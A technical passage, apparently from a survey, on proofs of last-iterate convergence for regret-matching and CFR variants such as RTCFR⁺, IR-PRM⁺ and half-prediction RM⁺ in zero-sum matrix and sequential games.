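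These repairs make regret matching less convenient, because the methods now have a step size η and are no longer scale-invariant. The minimum sum of 1 is an absolute number, so if all payoffs become 100 times larger, η has to become 100 times smaller. The permitted η also shrinks as the number of actions grows. Goofspiel with four cards, written as a matrix, has 72 rows and 7,808 columns, so the limit on η is below 1/19,000, smaller than any step size Cai and colleagues tried in their main experiments. ExRM⁺ also loses the guarantee of small regret against arbitrary opponents, which smooth PRM⁺ keeps.

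The proofs also do not explain why ordinary PRM⁺ works with alternating updates. Smooth PRM⁺ succeeds on the 3×3 game, which supports the view that short regret vectors cause simultaneous PRM⁺ to fail there. But alternating PRM⁺ needs neither a minimum regret sum nor restarts, so something else must keep it stable.

### Games beyond the Minty condition

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Smooth Regret Matching+ Variants in Learning Nash Equilibria* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends convergence to games that satisfy only the weak Minty condition. Under this condition, the players' payoff directions may point slightly away from the solution, by an amount limited by their size. A game's payoffs can satisfy the condition while the regrets computed from them do not, so the proof rewrites the regret-matching update as a gradient-type update on the strategies themselves, where the condition holds.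 It then shows that the distance between accumulated regrets goes to zero. The resulting method, SOGRM⁺, is guaranteed to converge in its last iterate and has a finite-time rate for its best iterate.

This adds to the available methods but does not cover any more of the games considered here, since every two-player zero-sum matrix game already satisfies the ordinary Minty condition. SOGRM⁺ is also smoothed, so the objections about step size and scale apply to it too.

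### Altering the payoffs

Smoothing leaves the game as it is. The alternative is to give the players a reason to stay near some reference strategies. With references p and q, the new problem is

max over x, min over y, of xᵀAy − (μ/2)·‖x − p‖² + (μ/2)·‖y − q‖².

Each player's payoff now includes a penalty, with weight μ, for moving away from the reference. This regularized game has exactly one equilibrium ẑ. At any other pair of strategies z, the players' gains from switching to ẑ add up to at least μ·‖z − ẑ‖². In rock-paper-scissors without the penalty, the gains from switching to equilibrium always add up to zero, so nothing pulls the players towards it.

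The pull is strong enough to make even plain gradient descent ascent converge linearly to ẑ. In matching pennies with μ = 0.1 and the best step size, about 0.025, the squared distance to ẑ shrinks by 0.25 per cent per round, which adds a correct digit about every 1,840 rounds. But ẑ is not the equilibrium of matching pennies. If the references are at distance D from the true equilibrium, ẑ is at distance

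D · μ/√(μ² + 4),

or about D/20. With fixed references, the strategies converge quickly to this wrong point and stay there. Ren and colleagues show that the gap of ẑ in the original matrix game is at most 2μ.

So the method replaces the references with ẑ and solves the next regularized game. In matching pennies, each replacement divides the distance to the true equilibrium by another 20. A larger μ makes each regularized game easier to solve, but each replacement then reduces the distance by less. With μ = 1, gradient descent ascent can reduce the squared distance to ẑ by 20 per cent per round, but a replacement reduces the distance to the true equilibrium by a factor of 2.2.

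Whether the whole run converges linearly depends on how fast the learner solves each regularized game. If the learner always reduces its starting error tenfold in the same number of rounds, it needs only a fixed number of rounds per game, as with restarts, and the run converges linearly. If its guarantee is C/√T with the same C for every game, each halving of the error takes four times as many rounds as the last, and over the whole run the error falls only like one over the square root of the total number of rounds.

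Ren and colleagues prove that several variants of regret matching reach the regularized equilibrium at a best-iterate rate of 1/√T. For the original game, they prove convergence without a rate, assuming the learner solves every regularized game exactly. Their adaptive method replaces the references only when the gap has halved, and the resulting bound on the distance in the n-th game is a constant times 1/2^n plus a constant times 1/√T. They call this linear convergence, but the first term converges linearly in the number of games rather than in the number of rounds, and the second converges sublinearly.

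### Regularized game trees and RTCFR⁺

Julien Pérolat and others applied this idea to sequential games in 2021, with a proof for players who adjust their strategies continuously in time. Mingyang Liu and others proved a last-iterate result for CFR with discrete rounds in 2023. Both used gradient-type learners at the information sets, but such learners are usually slower in practice than regret matching. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games* (2023), Meng, Zhang and colleagues replaced these learners with RM⁺ and called the method Reward Transformation CFR⁺ (RTCFR⁺).

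In a game tree, the penalty alone is not enough. A learner's counterfactual values depend on the player's behavioural strategy further down the tree, and each probability in that strategy is the ratio of two sequence-form entries. When a player almost never reaches an information set, a tiny change in the sequence form can completely change the behaviour there. RTCFR⁺ therefore also perturbs the game by requiring every action at every information set to have probability at least γ.

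For any fixed μ and γ above zero, Meng and colleagues prove that the current strategies of CFR⁺ converge to the equilibrium of the perturbed, regularized game. The proof is easiest to follow for a matrix game, where it works even with γ = 0. Let r_t be the totals, g_t the regrets of round t and ĝ the regrets at the regularized equilibrium ẑ. No action can have a positive regret at equilibrium, so no entry of ĝ is positive, and the potential

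V_t = ½·‖r_t − ẑ‖² − η·ĝᵀr_t

is never negative. In each round, the pull towards ẑ lowers V by at least ημ·‖z_t − ẑ‖². The finite step can raise it by at most η²·‖g_t − ĝ‖²/2, which is at most η²C·‖z_t − ẑ‖² for some constant C. With η = μ/(2C) the pull wins, and the squared distances ‖z_t − ẑ‖² have a finite sum.

This argument avoids the Lipschitz problem by comparing each round's regrets with those at equilibrium rather than with those of the previous round. The difference depends only on the strategies, so it does not matter if the totals are close to zero. The proof also needs a small step size, but every run of CFR⁺ is equivalent to one with a small enough step size, because dividing the initial totals and η by the same number divides all later totals by that number and leaves the strategies unchanged.

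A finite sum of squared distances implies convergence and a best-iterate rate of 1/√T, but not a linear rate. In a game tree, C also contains the factor γ^(−2H), where H is the largest number of moves in one play. The longest line of Kuhn poker is check, bet, call, so H = 3, and with the experiments' starting value γ = 10⁻¹⁰ the factor is 10⁶⁰. The guarantee is therefore too weak to be useful for runs of any feasible length.

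To approach the original game, RTCFR⁺ halves γ and replaces the references with the current strategies every 100 rounds. For the convergence of this outer loop, Meng and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that the equilibria of the perturbed games approach those of the original game. They do not analyse what happens when CFR⁺ solves each perturbed game only approximately, as it does after 100 rounds.

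RTCFR⁺ keeps the regret totals when the references change. When Meng and colleagues instead reset them to zero, the method did not converge on any game they tried. After such a reset, the regrets of a single round determine the next strategy, so the progress of the previous rounds is lost. The restarts of ExRM⁺ avoid this because they reduce the totals without changing their proportions. But because RTCFR⁺ keeps the totals, the starting value of V does not shrink as the strategies approach equilibrium, so the halving argument does not apply.

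### How RTCFR⁺ performs

Meng and colleagues ran all methods with alternating updates for 20,000 rounds on nine games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small Battleship, liar's dice with four, five and six sides, and Goofspiel with four, five and six cards. With μ = 0.001 and the same settings throughout, the last iterate of RTCFR⁺ beat that of CFR⁺ in every game. It also beat the earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees, except in small games such as Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel, where OGDA was ahead and Liu's method was ahead early on.

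PCFR⁺, which has no such guarantee, was a much closer competitor. Neither it, RTCFR⁺ nor a predictive version of RTCFR⁺ was consistently best. RTCFR⁺ beat all other methods only after Meng and colleagues had tuned it separately for each game, using eight values of μ and five intervals between reference changes:

| Game | Best μ | Rounds per reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.1 | 10 |
| Leduc poker | 0.001 | 100 |
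| Battleship | 0.1 | 50 |
| Liar's dice, 4 sides | 0.01 | 10 |
| Liar's dice, 5 sides | 0.0005 | 10 |
| Liar's dice, 6 sides | 0.005 | 100 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.1 | 10 |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 0.05 | 100 |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 0.005 | 50 |

The best μ varies by a factor of 200 and follows no obvious pattern, even within one family of games. If μ is too small, CFR⁺ does not get close to the perturbed equilibrium, no matter how long each stage lasts. If it is too large, the references have to be changed too many times. μ also has to change with the scale of the payoffs, because it weighs a penalty against them. The conference version, *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes CFR⁺ as parameter-free. CFR⁺ has no step size to tune, but RTCFR⁺ has three other parameters, and setting them automatically is still an open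 problem.

Ren and colleagues point to another weakness in how RM⁺ accumulates regret, which discounting can fix. In their example, from Brown and Sandholm, a single player chooses among payoffs of 1, 0 and −1,000,000. After a uniform first round, the first two actions have cumulative regrets of 333,334 and 333,333. RM⁺ then needs 471,407 rounds to settle on the better one, because each round's regret is tiny compared with these totals. Weighting each round's regret in proportion to the round number reduces this to 970 rounds.

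These proofs do not explain why PCFR⁺ converges linearly. The proof for RTCFR⁺ depends on the pull of the penalty. With μ = 0, the only term certain to remain is the one that raises the potential, as in rock-paper-scissors, where simultaneous RM⁺ spirals outwards. Cai and colleagues adapt the argument of Meng and colleagues to prove that RM⁺ converges in games with a strict equilibrium. There the pull comes from the payoffs, because the gains from switching to the equilibrium are at least a constant times the squared distance to it. In games that require mixed strategies, a proof for the original payoffs needs another source of progress, such as the prediction in PCFR⁺.

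*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) proves a linear rate for a form of regret matching that remains scale-invariant and evaluates the payoffs only once per round.

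## Proofs that unmodified regret matching variants converge

The methods in the benchmarks do not use smoothing, restarts or altered payoffs. Zhang and colleagues avoided these too, and changed only how regret matching uses its prediction. The resulting algorithm, IR-PRM⁺, has no parameters and remains scale-invariant. Between September and November 2026, three groups extended Zhang and colleagues' analysis until it covered simultaneous, alternating and extragradient updates on every matrix game.

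### The IR-PRM⁺ update

A player enters round t with nonnegative regret totals r_t and a vector m_t of predicted payoffs. The round has three steps:

1. Add the predicted payoffs to the totals, subtract a number γ_t from every entry and replace negative entries with zero. Choose γ_t so that the result, p_t = [r_t + m_t − γ_t·**1**]₊, is exactly as long as r_t.
2. Play each action with probability proportional to its entry in p_t.
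3. Observe the actual payoffs u_t and set r_{t+1} = [r_t + u_t − (u_tᵀx_t)·**1** + c_t·**1**]₊, where c_t = m_tᵀx_t − γ_t.

The third step is the RM⁺ update plus a nonnegative bonus c_t, which is the same for every action. If all totals are zero, the player ignores the prediction and keeps the default strategy.

Suppose the totals are (3, 4), with length 5, and the predicted payoffs are (2, 0). Their sum is (5, 4). Subtracting γ = 1 from each entry gives (4, 3), which also has length 5. The player therefore chooses the first action with probability 4/(4 + 3) = 4/7. If the prediction is correct, the player earns 8/7, the bonus is 8/7 − 1 = 1/7, and the new totals are (4, 3). Without the bonus, as in PRM⁺, the new totals would be (27/7, 20/7), whose length is about 4.8.

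Finding γ_t means solving a quadratic equation. If exactly k entries stay positive, and these entries of r_t + m_t have sum s and sum of squares s₂, then

γ_t = (s − √(s² − k(s₂ − ‖r_t‖²)))/k.

Sorting the entries and trying each k finds the right one, and a selection algorithm does it in linear time.

The shift gives the same result as feeding the prediction to ordinary RM⁺ in infinitely many tiny portions. Each portion of regret is perpendicular to the current totals, so the vector of totals turns without getting longer. In the example, it moves along a circle of radius 5 from (3, 4) to (4, 3).

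The length cannot fall in the third step either. In every coordinate where p_t is positive, the new totals are at least p_t plus a vector perpendicular to p_t. Their inner product with p_t is therefore at least ‖p_t‖², so they must be at least as long as p_t. If the actual payoffs in the example are (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), the totals become (16/7, 37/7), and the length rises from 5 to about 5.76.

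The prediction m_t can be the previous payoff, u_{t−1}. The extragradient version, IREG-PRM⁺, instead uses the payoffs at the trial strategies x̃_t and ỹ_t, which are proportional to the stored totals.

### A step size that adapts to prediction errors

The inverse of the length acts as a step size because of how the totals determine the strategy. Write S_t for the sum of a player's totals, so that r_t = S_t·x_t in RM⁺. If S_t barely changes in one round, dividing the RM⁺ update by it gives

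x_{t+1} ≈ [x_t + g_t/S_t]₊.

This update is close to a projected gradient step of size 1/S_t. Subtracting the earned payoff roughly keeps the probabilities summing to one, and the reset keeps them nonnegative. With totals of (3, 4), S_t is 7, so a regret of 0.1 changes a probability by roughly 0.1/7. For a player with n actions, S_t lies between the length of the vector of totals and √n times that length, so either S_t or the length can serve as the inverse step size.

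In IR-PRM⁺, the length grows only when predictions are wrong. Let e_t be the prediction error u_t − m_t minus its average under x_t. If the totals start at zero, the same Pythagorean argument as for RM⁺ shows that ‖r_{T+1}‖² is at most the sum of ‖e_t‖² over t = 1, …, T.

AdOGD applies the same idea to ordinary gradient steps. It stores a strategy x̃_t and uses the updates

x_t = Π(x̃_t + η_t·m_t),

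x̃_{t+1} = Π(x̃_t + η_t·u_t),

where Π is the projection onto the probability distributions and η_t is one over the square root of the summed squared prediction errors ‖u − m‖² of all earlier rounds. If those errors add up to 25, the step size is 0.2. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 makes η_t 100 times smaller, which leaves the strategies unchanged.

This similarity is the main reason Zhang and colleagues see little special about regret matching. They think PCFR⁺ works well because it takes steps much like those of gradient descent, with a step size of about the theoretically right magnitude at every information set.

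### The scale-invariant RVU bound

In 2015 Vasilis Syrgkanis, Alekh Agarwal, Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire introduced a type of regret bound called RVU, short for "regret bounded by variation in utilities". For an optimistic method with step size η it has the form

Reg ≤ a/η + η·Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖² − (b/η)·Σ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖²,

with positive constants a and b. A player's regret grows when the payoffs vary and falls when the player moves. In self-play one player's movement causes the other's payoff variation, so for a small enough η the terms cancel when the two bounds are added.

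For IR-PRM⁺ the negative term comes from the bonuses. They inflate every total, so the largest total exceeds the true regret by at least the sum of all c_t:

Reg ≤ ‖r_{T+1}‖ − Σ c_t.

To see how large a bonus is, take the inner product of m_t − γ_t·**1** with p_t. Since p_t is proportional to x_t, this equals c_t times the sum of p_t's entries. Since p_t = r_t + m_t − γ_t·**1** wherever p_t is positive, it also equals ‖p_t‖² − r_tᵀp_t. The two vectors have the same length, so this is half of ‖p_t − r_t‖². Therefore

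c_t = ‖p_t − r_t‖² / (2 · sum of the entries of p_t).

In the example this is 2/14 = 1/7, as before. The more the prediction turns the totals, the larger the bonus. Zhang and colleagues express this in terms of strategies and obtain

Reg ≤ √(Σ‖e_t‖²) − (1/(2n))·Σ ‖r_t‖·‖x_t − x̃_t‖².

The bound contains no step size, and multiplying all payoffs by 100 multiplies every term by 100. It was the first bound of this type for a regret matching method without added parameters.

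### From the bound to a convergence rate

Under extragradient updates, the row player's prediction error is Ay_t − Aỹ_t, so it is at most a constant times the column player's movement from ỹ_t to y_t. Let D_X and D_Y be the square roots of the two players' total squared movements from trial to played strategies. Apart from a fixed contribution of the opening rounds, the two bounds become

Reg_X ≤ K·D_Y − b·D_X²,

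Reg_Y ≤ K·D_X − b·D_Y²,

where K depends on the payoffs and the numbers of actions. The constant b is positive because the lengths never fall below their first nonzero values. The regrets in a zero-sum game cannot add up to less than zero, so

b·(D_X² + D_Y²) ≤ K·(D_X + D_Y).

The left-hand side grows quadratically in D_X and D_Y and the right-hand side only linearly, so D_X + D_Y is at most 2K/b, however long the run lasts. Each player's regret is therefore also bounded by a constant, and the gap of the average strategies falls like 1/T.

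The finite sum of squared movements also gives a rate for individual rounds. If the sum is C, at least one of the first T rounds has a squared movement of at most C/T. A small movement implies a small gap, because the totals change direction noticeably if some action is predicted to gain much more than the trial strategy. The size of this change depends on the length of the totals, which is bounded by a constant. So the best of the first T pairs has a gap of at most a constant divided by √T.

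This last step needs the reset to zero. IR-PRM, the version without it, also has constant regret, but an action with a large negative total can have a high predicted payoff and still get probability zero. The strategy then stays the same while the gap is large, and the best-iterate rate does not hold.

The constants in these results depend on the game, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether constants polynomial in the numbers of actions would suffice. One of the constants is the length of the first nonzero regret vector, which can be tiny if the initial strategies are nearly optimal.

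AdOGD satisfies a similar bound with two negative terms, one for the movement from x̃_t to x_t and one for the movement from x_t to x̃_{t+1}. These terms cover the whole path between consecutive played strategies, so AdOGD's guarantees also hold with previous-payoff prediction. The bound for IR-PRM⁺ has no term for the movement from x_t to x̃_{t+1}. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved their result for IREG-PRM⁺ and left the simultaneous and alternating versions open, although these were faster in their benchmark when measured in matrix-vector products.

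### Previous payoffs and alternating updates

The missing half follows from the growth of the regret vector's length. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, noticed that the update after play can turn the regret vector only by making it longer. The cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is at least the old length divided by the new one. In the example, the vector turned from (4, 3) to (16/7, 37/7) while its length rose from 5 to about 5.76, and the cosine equals the ratio of the two lengths.

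Write N_t^X and N_t^Y for the lengths of the two players' regret vectors. The row player's length then obeys the recurrence

N_{t+1}^X − N_t^X ≤ κ/(N_t^X·N_t^Y) · [ N_t^Y·‖y_t − ỹ_t‖²/(2n) + (N_t^Y − N_{t−1}^Y) ],

where n is now the column player's number of actions, and the column player's length obeys the mirror image. The constant κ is 2(1 + √m)²(1 + √n)² times the squared largest singular value of A.

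The factor 1/N_t^X appears because a prediction error of a given size adds less length to a long vector than to a short one. The factor 1/N_t^Y appears because the opponent's strategy changes less when the opponent's vector is long, which makes the prediction error smaller. As either vector gets longer, the growth of both therefore slows.

Once the product of the lengths reaches 4κ, the coefficient in front of the bracket is at most 1/4. In matching pennies this happens when both lengths are about 33. Let S be the sum of the two lengths and H the sum of all movement terms from both players' brackets so far. Summing the recurrences from that point on gives S ≤ C₀ + H/3 for some constant C₀. The RVU bounds give H ≤ S because the regrets sum to at least zero. So S ≤ 1.5·C₀, and both lengths stay bounded. If the product never reaches 4κ, the lengths are also bounded, because Sullins and Kash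 start both at 1. They also extend the proof to totals that start at zero.

Simultaneous IR-PRM⁺ with previous-payoff prediction therefore has constant regret, and the sum of its squared gaps over all iterations is finite. The finite sum gives the 1/√T rate for the best iterate and implies that the gap of the current strategies goes to zero, so they approach the set of equilibria.

The same argument works when the players alternate updates. The row player updates after the column player, whose length may already have grown, so the row player's coefficient is 1/(N_t^X·N_{t+1}^Y). This is no larger than before, and the same threshold suffices. The column player's regret now involves y_{t−1} instead of y_t, but this changes the total by at most the growth of the column player's length over the run, which is finite.

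### Why the length may shrink a little

Nguyen and colleagues obtained the results for alternating IR-PRM⁺ independently, by a method that also covers half-prediction RM⁺, whose regret vector can get shorter. They count each payoff vector twice. Under alternation, the row player meets Ay_t first with x_t and then, after updating, with x_{t+1}. The alternating regret

max over x of Σ (2x − x_t − x_{t+1})ᵀAy_t

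includes both meetings. When one adds the column player's version, the payments cancel again, except for one term from the start of the run and one from the end. The sum is therefore 2T times the gap of the averages plus a bounded amount. Nguyen and colleagues then prove an RVU-type bound for this quantity.

Their treatment of half-prediction RM⁺ depends on how the length changes. If the learner adds a share λ of the last regret, its new regret g_t is perpendicular to r_t + λg_{t−1}. As long as no entry reaches zero,

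‖r_{t+1}‖² − ‖r_t‖² = ‖g_t‖² − 2λ·g_tᵀg_{t−1}.

Summed over a run, and apart from terms at its two ends, the right-hand side is

(1 − 2λ)·Σ‖g_t‖² + λ·Σ‖g_t − g_{t−1}‖².

With λ below 1/2, the length keeps growing even if the regrets hardly change from round to round, so the steps become smaller than necessary. For such λ, Nguyen and colleagues construct payoffs that change very little overall but still cause alternating regret of order √T. With λ above 1/2, the first sum reduces the length, possibly towards zero. The first sum vanishes only at λ = 1/2, where the length responds only to changes in the regrets. Nguyen and colleagues prove that 1/2 is the only fixed value of λ for which the alternating bound holds for every bounded sequence of payoffs.

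The length can still fall for a while. To control this, Nguyen and colleagues use the corrected squared length

f_t = ‖r_t‖² − ½·‖r_t − r_{t−1}‖².

The product g_tᵀg_{t−1} is at most half the sum of the two squared lengths, so ‖r_t‖² can fall in one round by at most ½‖g_{t−1}‖² − ½‖g_t‖². The correction offsets exactly this amount, so f_t never decreases. When the regret vector first becomes nonzero, f_t is half its squared length. The vector's length therefore never drops below 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of its length in that round, which bounds the step size from above.

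A length that never decreases is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Half-prediction RM⁺ has the same guarantees as alternating IR-PRM⁺ without having to solve for γ_t, which is consistent with its better running times in the November 2026 benchmark.

### Norm saturation

In IREG-PRM⁺, the lengths never decrease and cannot exceed a constant, so each converges to a finite limit. Li and Huang call this norm saturation. It means that the method's step size, which the user does not choose, converges to a positive value. They show that saturation is equivalent to a finite total squared movement, so it already follows from the result of Zhang and colleagues, but they also give an explicit bound on the lengths.

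Let τ be the first round in which both players have nonzero totals. Set K_i = (1 + √n_i)·s, where n_i is player i's number of actions and s is the largest singular value of A, and set α_i = N_i(τ)/(2n_i), where N_i is the player's length. With M the larger of K₁²/α₂ and K₂²/α₁, and Q = N₁(τ)² + N₂(τ)², the lengths satisfy in every round

N₁ + N₂ ≤ M + √(M² + 2Q).

The proof is short. The squared lengths grow by at most the squared prediction errors, which are at most K_i² times the opponent's squared movement. The RVU bounds limit the total movement, weighted by the α_i, to N₁ + N₂. Hence N₁² + N₂² ≤ Q + M·(N₁ + N₂), and solving this quadratic inequality gives the bound.

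In the coin game from the first section, the first regret vectors have length 0.25. This gives M ≈ 639, so the lengths can never add up to more than about 1,280. In a run of the game, the lengths are about 1.8 and 4.0 after nine rounds and are barely growing. The bound is loose mainly because it divides by the small first length.

### Convergence to a single equilibrium

A vanishing gap does not rule out that the strategies keep drifting. Suppose the row player in rock-paper-scissors has two identical copies of rock. Any split of rock's 1/3 probability between the copies gives an equilibrium strategy, so the strategies could shift weight back and forth forever. The finite total squared movement does not prevent this, because steps of size 1/t have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum.

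Nguyen and colleagues excluded such drift for alternating IR-PRM⁺ and half-prediction RM⁺ in November 2026, and Li and Huang adapted the argument to IREG-PRM⁺ in a revision of their September paper. The extragradient case is the simpler one. Take any equilibrium (a, b) and follow the potential

V_t = aᵀr_t^X + bᵀr_t^Y,

where r_t^X and r_t^Y are the players' regret totals. In round t, the first term grows by at least aᵀAy_t − x_tᵀAy_t and the second by at least x_tᵀAy_t − x_tᵀAb, since bonuses and resets can only add to the totals. The earned payoffs cancel. What remains is aᵀAy_t − x_tᵀAb, which is never negative, because a guarantees the row player at least the value of the game and b prevents the row player from getting more.

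So V_t never decreases, and because the lengths are bounded, it converges. This holds for every equilibrium at once. Now choose (a, b) to be an equilibrium to which the strategies return arbitrarily closely, again and again, and consider

‖a‖·N_t^X + ‖b‖·N_t^Y − V_t.

This quantity is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it is zero only if the players' totals point in the directions of a and b. It converges because the lengths and V_t do. It goes to zero along the rounds in which the strategies return to (a, b), so its limit is zero. The directions of the totals therefore converge to those of a and b, and the strategies converge to the equilibrium (a, b).

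When the players update alternately, the earned payoffs do not cancel, because the column player's regret involves y_{t−1}. Nguyen and colleagues must therefore also show that the column player gains enough by moving from y_{t−1} to y_t. Sullins and Kash prove that simultaneous IR-PRM⁺ with previous-payoff prediction converges to the set of equilibria. Their result implies convergence to a single point only if the equilibrium is unique.

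### Which methods the theorems cover

On matrix games, the results for methods without smoothing, restarts or altered payoffs are as follows:

| Learner | Simultaneous | Alternating | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-PRM⁺ | gap goes to zero, best iterate 1/√T | single equilibrium, best iterate 1/√T | single equilibrium, best iterate 1/√T |
| Half-prediction RM⁺ | fails on a 4×4 game | single equilibrium, best iterate 1/√T | no result |
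| PRM⁺ | fails in runs on the 3×3 game | no general guarantee | no general guarantee |
| AdOGD | best iterate 1/√T | average 1/T | best iterate 1/√T |

The entry for alternating AdOGD is based on a remark by Nguyen and colleagues, who omit the details. Zhang and colleagues, as well as Sullins and Kash, extend their results to CFR on some sequential games.

The most important gap in the table is alternating PRM⁺, the learner inside the PCFR⁺ that solvers use. Nobody has proved that its average, best or last iterate converges on every matrix game. The approach of Nguyen and colleagues fails here for two reasons. Their estimate of what a player gains by updating includes the change in the squared length, which can be negative in PRM⁺, and the method does not bound the accumulated loss. The estimate also weights the player's movement by the current length, so large movements contribute almost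 nothing to it if the length shrinks towards zero.

A sharper estimate cannot fix this, because the alternating bound is false for PRM⁺ on the shrinking payoff sequence described earlier. Alternating PRM⁺ could still converge in self-play, since half-prediction RM⁺ converges under alternation even though it violates the standard RVU bound on some payoff sequences.

### What is missing for a linear rate

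Even for the covered methods, the guarantees are much weaker than the convergence seen in experiments. The 1/√T rate holds only for the best iterate. The theorems give no rate for the last iterate, because a finite sum of squared gaps only limits how often the gap can be large. For example, if the gap were 1/k in round 2^k and zero in all other rounds, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the gap would still be 0.05 in round 2^20, after about a million rounds.

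V_t rises towards a limit, but no inequality bounds how much of the remaining distance it covers in each round, as one does for the potential in the OGDA proof.

The lengths of the regret vectors add a further difficulty. Li and Huang show that one round of IREG-PRM⁺ leaves a pair of nonzero regret vectors unchanged exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium, regardless of the vectors' lengths. The possible end points therefore form a cone rather than a single point, and the final step size depends on the whole run. A proof of a linear rate has to show first that the step size converges, which follows from norm saturation, and then that the strategies contract at the limiting step size. Li and Huang prove this contraction near a unique equilibrium if the limiting step size is small enough.

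## Why the matrix-game results do not fully carry over to sequential games

Some of the theory carries over to sequential games. Sequence-form strategies form a polytope, so methods that update the whole strategy at once converge linearly, as Lee and colleagues proved. But the solvers in the benchmarks run CFR, whose separate learners receive counterfactual values, so these learners are not playing a zero-sum game with a bilinear payoff.

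### The counterfactual payoff operator

Write z_j for the strategy at information set j and z for all these strategies together, for both players. The counterfactual payoff of action a at j is

F_j(z)[a] = D_j(z)[a] + Σ_k F_k(z)ᵀz_k.

The first term adds up the payoffs at the ends of the tree that follow a without another move by the same player, each multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. The sum runs over the information sets k at which the player may have to move next after a. The payoffs at j therefore depend on the opponent's strategies and on the player's own later strategies, but not on z_j.

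The effect is already visible in a small tree. Player 1 either takes a sure payoff of 1 or enters a round of matching pennies with stakes of 0.5, which player 1 wins if the coins match. Let e be the probability that player 1 enters. Let a be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and b the same difference for player 2. Matching pennies then pays player 1 an average of 0.5ab, and CFR uses three learners:

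| Learner | Payoffs of its two actions |
|---|---|
| Player 1, stay out or enter | 1 and 0.5ab |
| Player 1, heads or tails | 0.5b and −0.5b |
| Player 2, heads or tails | −0.5ea and 0.5ea |

Counterfactual values leave out a player's own reach probability but include the opponent's. Player 1's coin learner therefore gets its full payoffs even if player 1 never enters, while the payoffs of player 2's coin learner shrink in proportion to e, the probability that player 1 enters.

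This mismatch breaks monotonicity, which for payoffs rather than losses means that (F(z) − F(z′))ᵀ(z − z′) is never positive. It fails, for example, when player 1 stays out for certain in both z and z′, and both players show heads in z and tails in z′. Player 1's coin learner then contributes 2 to the product. In ordinary matching pennies, player 2's learner would contribute −2 and cancel it, but here its payoffs are zero because player 1 stays out, so the total is 2.

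The error bound can also fail. Suppose player 1 stays out and shows heads with probability 1 − t, while player 2 shows heads with probability 1/2 + t. Player 1's coin learner can gain only 2t², and the other two learners can gain nothing, but the nearest point at which no learner can gain is √2·t away. The ratio of gain to distance goes to zero with t, so no inequality of the form "total gain ≥ κ · distance" can hold for a fixed κ > 0. The weaker condition in the OGDA proof, which divides the gain by the distance moved, does hold in this tree. But the general proof of that condition requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, and counterfactual payoffs multiply probabilities from several information sets.

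### Reach probabilities as weights

Zhang and colleagues found a weaker property that CFR does have in many games. It follows from a standard decomposition of payoffs. Suppose player 1 changes from a strategy x to an equilibrium strategy x*, one information set at a time, starting at the top of the tree. The change at set j alters the payoff by F_j(z)ᵀ(x*_j − x_j) times the probability that player 1's own equilibrium moves lead to j, because player 1 already plays x* above j and still plays x below it. These changes sum to player 1's total gain from switching to x*.

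The same holds for player 2 and an equilibrium strategy y*. When the two gains are added, the payoff of the current pair cancels, which leaves

Σ_j w_j · F_j(z)ᵀ(z*_j − z_j) = U(x*, y) − U(x, y*) ≥ 0.

U is player 1's expected payoff, and w_j is the probability that the player who acts at j, following the equilibrium strategy, makes the moves that lead to j. As in a matrix game, the right-hand side cannot be negative.

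If every w_j is positive, as it is when the equilibrium has full reach, this is the weighted Minty condition, which means that the weighted sum of the learners' payoff directions never points away from z*. The weights correct the mismatch in the tree above, where the factor e appears in the payoffs of only one of the two coin learners.

A zero weight breaks the convergence proof. Let P_j² be the total squared movement of learner j from its trial strategies to the strategies it plays. Because payoffs at j depend on other learners, their movement can add to the regret at j, but only the movement of learner j reduces it. For positive constants K and β, the scale-invariant RVU bound therefore gives

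0 ≤ Σ_j w_j·K·(1 + Σ_k P_k) − β·Σ_j w_j·P_j².

If all weights are positive, the squares outgrow the linear terms, so the total movement is bounded. If some weight w_k is 0, the term P_k² drops out but P_k remains in the first sum, and the inequality no longer bounds it.

### A coin toss that nobody reaches

In the example tree, entering gives player 1 at most 0.5, so in every equilibrium player 1 stays out and its coin learner has weight zero. Player 2 has no earlier move, so its coin learner has weight 1, even though it gets no payoffs when player 1 stays out. Any coin strategy of player 2 is part of an equilibrium.

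No choice of positive weights and point z* satisfies the condition in this tree. Suppose player 1 stays out. Player 2's learner then contributes nothing to the weighted sum, and the learner that decides whether to enter contributes zero or less, whatever z* is. The remaining term is proportional to 0.5b(a* − a), which is negative whenever b and a* − a have opposite signs.

Simultaneous RM⁺ nevertheless solves the game at once. Suppose player 1 enters with probability 1/2 in round 1 and both players show heads with probability 3/4. From round 2 on, player 1 stays out, player 2 plays only tails, and the Nash gap is zero. Player 2 stays at tails because its payoffs are now exactly zero. Player 1's coin learner plays heads in round 2 and only tails from round 4, but this doesn't affect the outcome because player 1 stays out.

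With other learners, player 2's payoffs can shrink gradually as player 1 enters less often. Scale invariance solves only part of this problem. If player 1 entered with a constant probability of 0.01, player 2's payoffs and regret totals would both be a hundred times smaller than if player 1 always entered, so player 2's strategy would change just as fast. But if the probability falls during the run, the totals still reflect the earlier, larger payoffs. In IR-PRM⁺ the regret vector never gets shorter, so each new payoff moves the strategy less and less.

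How much this matters depends on the sure payoff. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, player 2 would have to show heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, or player 1 could do better by entering. Within this range, player 2 gets no signal once player 1 stays out, but if player 2 leaves it, player 1 starts entering again and the signal returns. The two players' learning therefore depends on whether player 1 is entering, and this dependence has no counterpart in a matrix game with a fixed set of active actions.

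### Convergence under full reach

The full-reach condition covers more games than it might seem to. Zhang and colleagues note that every strategy has full reach in a Bayesian game, where players act only once after receiving private information. A fully mixed equilibrium also has full reach, since it gives every action positive probability. Kuhn poker has no fully mixed equilibrium, but it does have an equilibrium with full reach, in which the first player checks with every card. The first player's own moves then reach all of its decision points with probability 1, and the second player acts only once, so every weight is 1.

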